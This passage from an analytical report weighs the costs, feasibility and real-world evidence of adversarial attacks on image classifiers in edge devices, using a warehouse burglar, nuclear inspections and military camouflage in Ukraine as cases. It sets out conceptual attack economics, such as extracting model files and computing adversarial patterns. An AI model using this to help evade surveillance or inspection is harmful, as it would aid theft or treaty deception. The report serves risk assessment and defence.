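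Evaluators also disagree about what the factors mean. Pickford and colleagues describe elapsed time as the time since somebody published the attack, while Common Criteria and *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) define it as the time an attacker needs to find the weakness and exploit it. Pickford and colleagues rate an electromagnetic attack on a car's control unit at 31 points, or very low feasibility, and a key-fob attack at 14, or medium. Under the second definition, the key-fob attack would score 18 if it took six months to develop, but its rating would still be medium.

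*Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), published by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was written for products such as payment terminals. It gives one score for the work of inventing an attack and another for the work of repeating it on another unit from written instructions. These two measures resemble F and m. For SafetyCore, the second score would be much lower than the first, because anyone can now run the published code.

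But ENISA adds the two scores, so the total doesn't depend on how many devices the attack works on. An attack that takes months to invent and a minute to repeat gets the same rating whether it works on one prototype or a million identical cameras. An assessor therefore has to consider n separately, along with what the attacker stands to gain or lose.

Scores from different schemes also cannot be compared. ENISA's bands start at different totals, and smartcard evaluators use their own tables and point values, according to *Attack Experts WG for CSVF* (2026), slides from GlobalPlatform, an industry body for secure chips.

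### When the defender calculates too

Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier*, treat the problem as a game in which both sides weigh costs. Their attacker pays a penalty for every failed attempt, whether or not anyone catches them. In the notation used here, with L as that penalty, an attack is worthwhile once its success rate exceeds

(m + L) / (V + L)

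For the prepared pattern, the threshold is 2,050 / 4,000, or about 51%. If failure carries no penalty, it falls to 50 / 2,000, or 2.5%. Samsinger and colleagues expect the penalty to be negligible in practice, because the law rarely punishes such attacks, and conclude that a rational attacker will almost always attack. This is plausible for somebody who uploads altered pictures from another country, but a burglar who has to stand in front of the camera faces a much higher threshold.

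The defender's difficulty is that adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. If protection costs a points of accuracy on ordinary pictures and gains b points on attacked ones, it is worthwhile when the share of attacked pictures exceeds

a / (a + b)

In Samsinger and colleagues' CIFAR-10 example, this share is about 17%. Costa and Pinto's 8-bit person detector lost 12.5 points on ordinary pictures and gained 39.3 under the Carlini–Wagner attack, so its share would be 12.5 / (12.5 + 39.3), or about 24%. Samsinger and colleagues think attackers may realistically control as little as 1% of inputs. If so, a rational defender might leave the model unprotected even though attackers always attack.

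Their calculation counts every mistake equally, which *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) rejects as unrealistic. If missing a burglar in one picture is as bad as 100 ordinary mistakes, the threshold for Costa and Pinto's detector falls from 24% to about 0.3%.

Protection can also change how often attackers try. If the operator always uses a protected model and attackers no longer gain enough from attacking, they stop, and the operator is left with lower accuracy and no benefit. If the operator then removes the protection, the attackers return. The stable outcome is for both sides to be unpredictable, with the operator protecting the model some of the time and the attackers attacking some of the time.

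Merkle, Samsinger and colleagues (2024) extended this work in *On the Economics of Adversarial Machine Learning*. They allowed each side any number of options and gave the attacker white-box, grey-box or black-box knowledge. To get realistic numbers, they tested three network architectures, two training procedures and four attacks in several variations. This produced 300 data points, each recording a network's accuracy with and without an attack and the computation each side needed. They then searched for each side's best strategies over a wide range of values and costs.

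They found that attacks which need little computation, and which researchers had dismissed as irrelevant, can be a rational choice. One is the universal perturbation, a single alteration that the attacker reuses on many pictures. Another is a transfer attack calculated in only a few optimization steps. Both succeed less often than the strongest attacks, but an attacker who pays for each calculation may still be better off using them. They measured computing costs, which would be a small part of a burglar's budget.

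Merkle and colleagues conclude that it is rational for the defender to hide as much of the system as possible. In the warehouse example, hiding the model file delays the pattern's advantage from the third use to the 14th. But once one person extracts the file, every camera that carries the same model loses this protection.

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* argues that white-box attacks are generally impractical, because an attacker who knows everything about a company's models and data must already have broken into its systems and could do more damage there by other means. The first point fits servers better than edge devices, because anyone can buy a camera and read its flash at home. The second still applies, since a burglar who can write to the target camera's flash would do better to raise the alarm threshold than to calculate an adversarial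 pattern.

### Cheaper preparation with AI tools

Vauda, in *Failure got cheap*, summarises a simple model that Carlini and colleagues published in May 2025. An attack's value is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a weakness and developing a way to exploit it. If language models sharply reduce that cost, thousands of niche programs become worth attacking, even though they have too few users to have repaid a human expert's time.

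The same reasoning applies to rare devices. With the invented numbers from the warehouse, the prepared pattern becomes the better choice at these points:

| Preparation cost | Pattern wins from |
|---|---|
| $10,000 | 14th use |
| $5,000 | 7th use |
| $1,000 | 2nd use |
| $500 | 1st use |

At $500, an attacker could afford a separate pattern for every warehouse. Varied models and frequent updates would then give little protection, because both work by making the attacker repeat the preparation.

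SC Media's *Cheap AI has changed the economics of hacking* similarly argues that cheap, specialised attack models let poorly funded groups run sustained campaigns. But neither Vauda nor SC Media measures how much time or money an attacker saves, and neither discusses neural networks on edge devices. The NeuroDeX decompiler and the forged brain signals are more direct evidence that language models can do part of the work, but they don't show how far F has fallen.

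Some costs will fall more slowly. The attack on Google's Edge TPU spends most of its time recording known networks, which better analysis code would not speed up. A burglar must still go to the warehouse, so m, q and L stay much the same. AI tools therefore help most with attacks that need a lot of analysis and little time at the target.

### Unknown probabilities and shorter careers

To use the formula, the burglar must estimate p, which is hard to do from published results. The traffic-sign stickers, for example, succeeded 51.6% of the time on average in the original papers' transfer tests, but only 6.67% of the time on commercial cars. Before preparation costs, the prepared pattern would earn about $780 per use at the first rate and lose about $117 at the second. If the success rate is below about 32%, the pattern earns less than covering the lens would, even if preparation costs nothing.

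A defender faces the same problem from the other side. *Cyber risk quantification for adversarial machine learning attack* simulates many outcomes, varying attack likelihoods and losses within ranges. In one example, the expected loss from a ransomware attack on a machine-learning system was about $1.6 million a year, with a chance of much larger losses. A burglar could also reason with ranges. If they think p is equally likely to be anywhere between 10% and 90%, there is a 28% chance that the pattern is worse than covering the lens, even if preparation is free.

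A burglar can reduce this uncertainty by testing the pattern on their own camera. The traffic-sign stickers either worked in every run or failed in every run, depending on the car, so a few tests on the right product would have been very informative. Testing also lets the burglar discard a bad pattern before risking arrest, which is another reason to buy an identical device.

The formula also assumes that the burglar can carry on after being caught. If an arrest ends their career, a 10% chance of arrest each time means they will commit at most ten burglaries on average, however many they plan. The $10,000 pattern is then the better choice only if they plan at least 30 burglaries, rather than 14. If the model file is readable, planning three is still enough. Protecting the file is therefore more valuable against such a burglar than under the original assumption.

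Defenders also adapt. After a few burglaries, the operator may study the recordings, notice the same strange shirt and warn the guards. Once this raises the burglar's chance of being caught while wearing the pattern from 10% to about 48%, covering the lens becomes the better option. The burglar can't predict when that will happen, so it makes sense to choose valuable targets first and recover the preparation costs quickly.

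### States and other attackers for whom money is no object

Preparation costs hardly matter when the possible gain is large enough. Suppose a host state in a nuclear inspection values a successful deception at $10 million and discovery at a loss of $10 million, and that the invented probabilities are the same as in the burglar's case. The state could spend almost $4 million preparing the pattern and, on the first use, still do better than by covering the lens. Encrypting the model file would not change the state's decision.

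Common Criteria warns against calculating an attacker's costs and gains too precisely. A highly motivated attacker will probably acquire whatever expertise and equipment the attack needs. But it is hard to estimate the probability of an attack from motivation, except at the extremes. It is also hard to put a price on the target, because its value depends on who is judging it.

Time and access can still limit a state. If an attack needs two weeks and the defender changes the secret key every week, Common Criteria rates the window of opportunity as "none" and treats the attack as impossible, whatever the attacker's budget. Inspectors can use the same principle by choosing devices at random or arriving at short notice, so that the host cannot finish preparing.

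The inspector can also raise q, the probability of detection. In the $10 million example, each extra ten percentage points adds $1 million to the host's expected loss per attempt. Hiding a file would add far less to the host's preparation costs. Raising q deters the host only if it fears discovery. A government that already intends to leave the treaty may put its loss from being caught, L, close to zero, so even a high chance of detection would not deter it.

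## What attackers have done in practice

Researchers carried out nearly all the attacks described so far, usually on devices they owned. Criminals and soldiers work under different pressures, and most of the evidence suggests they use much simpler methods.

### Blurred logos and cropped pictures

Gilmer and colleagues concluded in 2018 that many of the threat models in research papers were unrealistic. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues added case studies from industry. Several of the researchers worked for companies that face attacks on machine learning, including Meta and Norton. They also searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures, and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

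Researchers examined the records of a commercial phishing detector. A phishing page imitates the website of a bank or other company to steal passwords, and this detector uses several image classifiers to recognize copied logos and login forms. In July 2022 it flagged 9,174 pages as uncertain. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of them until they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples. The phishers had changed the style of the company's name on 25 of these pages, blurred the logo on 23, and cropped the logo or other parts on 20. They had left the name out on 16. Phishers have used similar tricks against text-recognition software for decades.

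Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot be certain how the phishers made any of these pages. Their sample also contains only pages that the detector flagged as uncertain, so it would miss any adversarial example that the detector confidently classified as harmless. The study is strong evidence that simple tricks are common and sometimes work, but weaker evidence that computed ones are rare.

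Another of their case studies describes how Facebook fights spam. A spammer has to get past checks for automated behaviour, fake or stolen accounts and unusual activity before an altered picture reaches the nudity classifier. Sending thousands of test pictures sets off the check for automated behaviour, and a blocked spammer usually can't tell which check was responsible. The warehouse camera may have only one network and one threshold, and a burglar can test pictures on their own copy without anybody noticing, so Facebook's experience is a poor guide to how hard the camera is to fool. But the burglar also has to beat the whole system, including any guard watching the monitor.

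### Why query counts misstate the cost

Researchers often measure the effort an attack takes by the number of queries it needs. Apruzzese and colleagues tested this measure on a 2021 contest in which participants altered ten phishing pages to evade seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams evaded every detector with every page, and the organizers ranked them by the number of queries they used.

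The winners needed 320 queries, the runners-up 343, the third-placed contestant 608 and the fourth team 9,982, about 31 times as many as the winners. These counts don't measure human effort. The winners were two researchers from the security company Kaspersky who finished on the last of the contest's 42 days. That is up to 84 person-days of work, compared with 12 for the third-placed contestant, who worked alone. The true difference is probably smaller, because the winners deliberately waited to see how others were doing. The fourth team seems to have automated its queries, which probably took little human effort.

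An attack on an edge device can have the same mismatch. The 50,000 queries that Huckelberry and colleagues sent to a microcontroller would take a burglar a few hours of waiting. Building and programming the circuit that imitates the camera's sensor could take much longer, but the query count doesn't include that time.

Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only 20% of the papers included experiments on real machine-learning systems, and 27% did not mention costs. The researchers recommend that every threat model cover the costs to both attacker and defender, including people's time.

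### The case against paying for robustness

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (final version October 2025), Edward Raff, Michel Benaroch and Andrew Farris advise most companies not to build robust models, meaning models that are hard to fool, because these cost more to train and make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. If a normal model is 95% accurate, 1% of its inputs are attacks and all mistakes are equally serious, a robust model is worthwhile only if it is at least 94.05% accurate, which is less than one percentage point below the normal model.

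They rate the threat to an average company as follows:

| Attacker's aim | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning the training data | Unrealistic | Unrealistic | Impractical |
| Stealing the model or its training data | Solvable | Solvable | Impractical |
| Evading the model | Realistic | Realistic | Impractical |

"Solvable" means that companies have good safeguards other than a robust model. These ratings are the researchers' judgments, not measurements. They doubt model theft partly because a thief could build a similar model more easily than steal one. This makes sense for a competitor, but a burglar wants a copy that makes the same mistakes as the camera.

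Raff and colleagues recommend defending against evasion by restricting who can use the model, adding hand-written rules, retraining regularly and having people check a random sample of the results. Restricting access works on a server, where the operator can demand a credit card or an access key, but a camera's manufacturer can't stop customers from showing pictures to a camera they own.

The researchers also reviewed eight well-known cases that others had presented as real-world attacks. Five were research demonstrations, and one was a data leak that could have made an attack easier. In another, Google accused Microsoft of copying its search results, which Microsoft denied. In the only clear crime, fraudsters in China used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past a government tax office's face recognition, and obtained $77 million with false invoices. Imitating real people required no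 knowledge of the model's gradients.

One demonstration closely resembles an attack on an edge device. Researchers took apart an antivirus product from Cylance and found a list it used to avoid false alarms. When they added text from this list to malicious files, the product classed the files as harmless. Raff and colleagues accept that a robust model was one of the few workable defences here, because Cylance had to put its product on customers' computers.

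They advise against robust models but make a general exception for models that users can reverse-engineer, which includes a model stored in a camera's flash memory. They also make exceptions for stolen models, governments, banks, other high-reward targets, and companies that supply models for other firms' products. Their advice therefore doesn't necessarily apply to edge devices. Their point that attackers prefer the easiest route still applies, because a burglar who has a copy of the model may still find it easier to shine a lamp at the camera.

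### RAND's tests with a Jeep, radar and voices

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues for the US research organization RAND, examines a military scenario in which one side, Red, wants to hide a valuable object from the other, Blue. Blue searches with airborne cameras, radar and intercepted radio messages. AI systems sort the data, and people review whatever the systems detect. The team assumed that Red could not break into Blue's computers, so Red had to change the object's appearance or its signals.

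Researchers first tested how much an attacker needs to know. They trained a small image classifier that was 73% accurate on CIFAR-10, then attacked it with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

| What Red knows about Blue's model | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 8% |
| Training data and architecture | 10% |
| Architecture only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
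| None of these | 18% |

Even the least informed attacker did great damage, but Red's training pictures were probably very similar to Blue's, and the team altered every picture digitally. They warn that results could differ for other models.

The team then attached printed patterns to a Jeep in the desert and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They had designed the patterns with full knowledge of the three detectors they used. The patterns cut detection almost to zero in digital tests. When filmed from the drone, they confused the detectors at around 100 feet (30 metres) but not higher, because the camera could no longer resolve them. To hide something from a distant surveillance aircraft, Red might need a pattern the size of a football field.

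This limit matters much less at the warehouse, where the burglar may pass within a few metres of the camera. It also matters less for a small attack drone, which gets close to its target.

Zhang and colleagues add that even a pattern with a 99% success rate would fail about once every 3.3 seconds in video at 30 frames a second. This assumes that each frame is an independent test. Successive frames are nearly identical, so a pattern that works in one will often work in the next, and the vehicle could stay hidden for longer.

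In the test with voices, crude methods reduced accuracy more than a computed attack did. Software that identifies speakers was right 82% of the time on unaltered recordings. The computed attack reduced this to 70%, adding static reduced it to 56%, and cutting the sampling rate by 10% reduced it to 32%, although listeners could not hear the difference. The team had designed the computed attack to fool software that turns speech into text, so the comparison was unfair.

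For radar, the team simulated foot-wide metal reflectors on top of military vehicles. The reflectors lowered the detector's score, which measures how well it finds vehicles and identifies their type, from 57 to 32 out of 100. Retraining the detector on pictures with reflectors brought the score back to 56. A reflector also appears as a bright spot, which might lead Blue to take a closer look.

The team concludes that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research suggests. It did not study decoys, which make a system report objects that aren't there, or attacks from inside the defender's network. A host state that has had an inspector's camera for months might be able to carry out an inside attack by adding a circuit behind the sensor.

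### Stripes, tyres and dummies in Ukraine

The most relevant field reports come from the war in Ukraine, because some drones there run target recognition on board. Photographs that appeared on social media in late May and early June 2026 are good evidence that somebody painted Russian military trucks with bold black-and-white patterns. TWZ's *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (2026) identifies two makes of truck, Ural and KamAZ, and at least two patterns.

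The purpose of the stripes is less certain. The Russian outlet www1.ru reports in *"Zebra" vs. Hornet UAV* (2026) that the paint is meant to counter the optics of the Hornet, a drone that Ukraine uses. Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* (2026) cites experts who think the patterns "may be designed" to disrupt AI targeting.

In UT Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas explains how the paint could work. A striped truck is "out of distribution", meaning that it looks unlike the trucks in the classifier's training pictures. The Russians would only have to guess that those pictures contained few striped trucks, and would not need a copy of the model. Humphreys expects any one pattern to work only until the drone's developers retrain the classifier on thousands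 of pictures of painted trucks, which he thinks would happen quickly. The experts in Chapple's *Zebra Trucks*, a report for Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, also expect such patterns to work only briefly.

This mechanism is plausible, but its effect is unmeasured. Measuring it would require comparing how often drones hit painted and unpainted trucks on the same roads. Strike videos can't provide that comparison because they show the painted trucks that drones hit, but not the ones that drones failed to recognize and flew past. The stripes could backfire if a human operator is watching, because they make the truck easier to see.

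Russia has also covered some of its most important military aircraft with tyres. According to TWZ, the US military has confirmed that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles that find their target by comparing it with stored images. This is evidence of Russia's aim, but again not of its success, and a missile can compare images without a neural network.

In November 2026, reports described mannequins posed as Russian soldiers. Miller (2026), in *Russia 'uses dummy soldiers' to fool Ukrainian drones*, suggests an AI system could mistake a dummy for a soldier and waste ammunition on it. DonPress' *Z-канал показал, как армия рф пытается обмануть украинские дроны* (2026) attributes the story to a pro-war Russian channel and describes dummy air-defence crews along supply roads. These claims come from parties to the war, and the dummies could just as well be meant to fool human drone pilots.

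Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* (December 2026) describes a dummy rocket launcher that Russian forces apparently placed in plain view near real equipment they had hidden much better. Footage from Ukrainian drone operators confirms that the decoy existed, but the incident doesn't show how a neural network would react to it.

*Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes how people reacted to a deception, and presents the effect on automated classifiers only as a proposal. In January 2025, while working in a command post at Pokrovsk in eastern Ukraine, Maurin made a fake radio call, pretending to be in a trench that the Russians might already have taken. Two soldiers came out of a bunker to check, which showed that the Russians had taken the trench. Maurin now runs a company that develops decoys, and so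 has a commercial interest in the idea.

The best-documented decoys in the war are designed to fool radar. Maurin describes unarmed Russian drones, made of foam or wood, with a special lens that makes them look like armed drones on radar. They cost less than $10,000 each, while a Western interceptor missile costs from several hundred thousand to several million dollars. A defender who fires a $500,000 missile at a $10,000 decoy spends 50 times as much as the attacker. Such decoys can be worth launching even if the defender recognizes most of them.

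### Why edge devices could be different

Most of the evidence that attackers use simple tactics comes from online services and military surveillance, where they usually can't get hold of the model. But attackers can buy an edge device and test its model for as long as they like. Nayan and colleagues found many unprotected models in Android apps, and the SafetyCore team has published its attack code. Much of Apruzzese and colleagues' evidence also dates from 2021 and 2022, before attackers could ask an AI agent to write any code they still needed.

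Attackers can also gain much more than the risk to an average company suggests, for example if one pattern works on every identical camera or if the attacker is a state deceiving nuclear inspectors.

These arguments show that computed attacks on edge devices are feasible and sometimes worth the effort, but not that anyone outside a laboratory has carried them out. Access to the device makes simple attacks easier. After taking over a Wyze camera, HiddenLayer's researchers could silence its person detector by editing a text file. An attacker has more reason to compute a pattern when they can't alter the victim's device, or when they expect somebody to check its files afterwards. These conditions fit a host under inspection better than most burglars.

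### What missing reports can and cannot show

An attack may be rarely reported because few people use it or because it usually goes unnoticed. Zhang and colleagues point out that attacks designed to hide objects are hard to detect because they are meant to go unnoticed.

Several things also have to happen before an attack is reported. Suppose operators notice half of all attacks on their cameras, perhaps because stock is missing. In a fifth of those cases they have a usable recording, and in a tenth of those they ask a specialist who recognizes the pattern and publishes the case. Only 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1% of attacks would then lead to a report. With these invented figures, 300 attacks would still have a 5% chance of producing no reports. A lack of reports would therefore be good evidence against thousands of attacks, but not against a few dozen.

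If a camera saves only pictures in which its network detects a person, a burglar who fools the network also avoids being recorded. The operator would find an empty shelf and probably suspect an employee or a broken camera.

Simple attacks are more likely to appear in incident databases because they are easier to notice. A covered lens produces a black picture, whereas a shirt printed with an adversarial pattern may look ordinary. The databases could therefore exaggerate the share of simple attacks, even if simple attacks are the most common.

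When people watch a system closely, a lack of reported attacks is better evidence that attacks are rare. Analysts regularly review the phishing detector's uncertain cases, so they would probably notice a widespread new trick that often left the detector uncertain. Nobody reviews uncertain cases from most cameras, sensors and meters.

The random checks that Raff and colleagues recommend work for frequent attacks but not rare ones. A camera that takes one picture a second takes about 31.5 million a year. If a burglar appears in 60 of them, a random check of 10,000 pictures has only a 2% chance of including any of the 60. An operator would do better to save one picture every ten seconds, whatever the network's answer, and keep them for a few weeks. A burglar who spent a minute in view would then appear in about six saved pictures, and the operator would know which night to look at.
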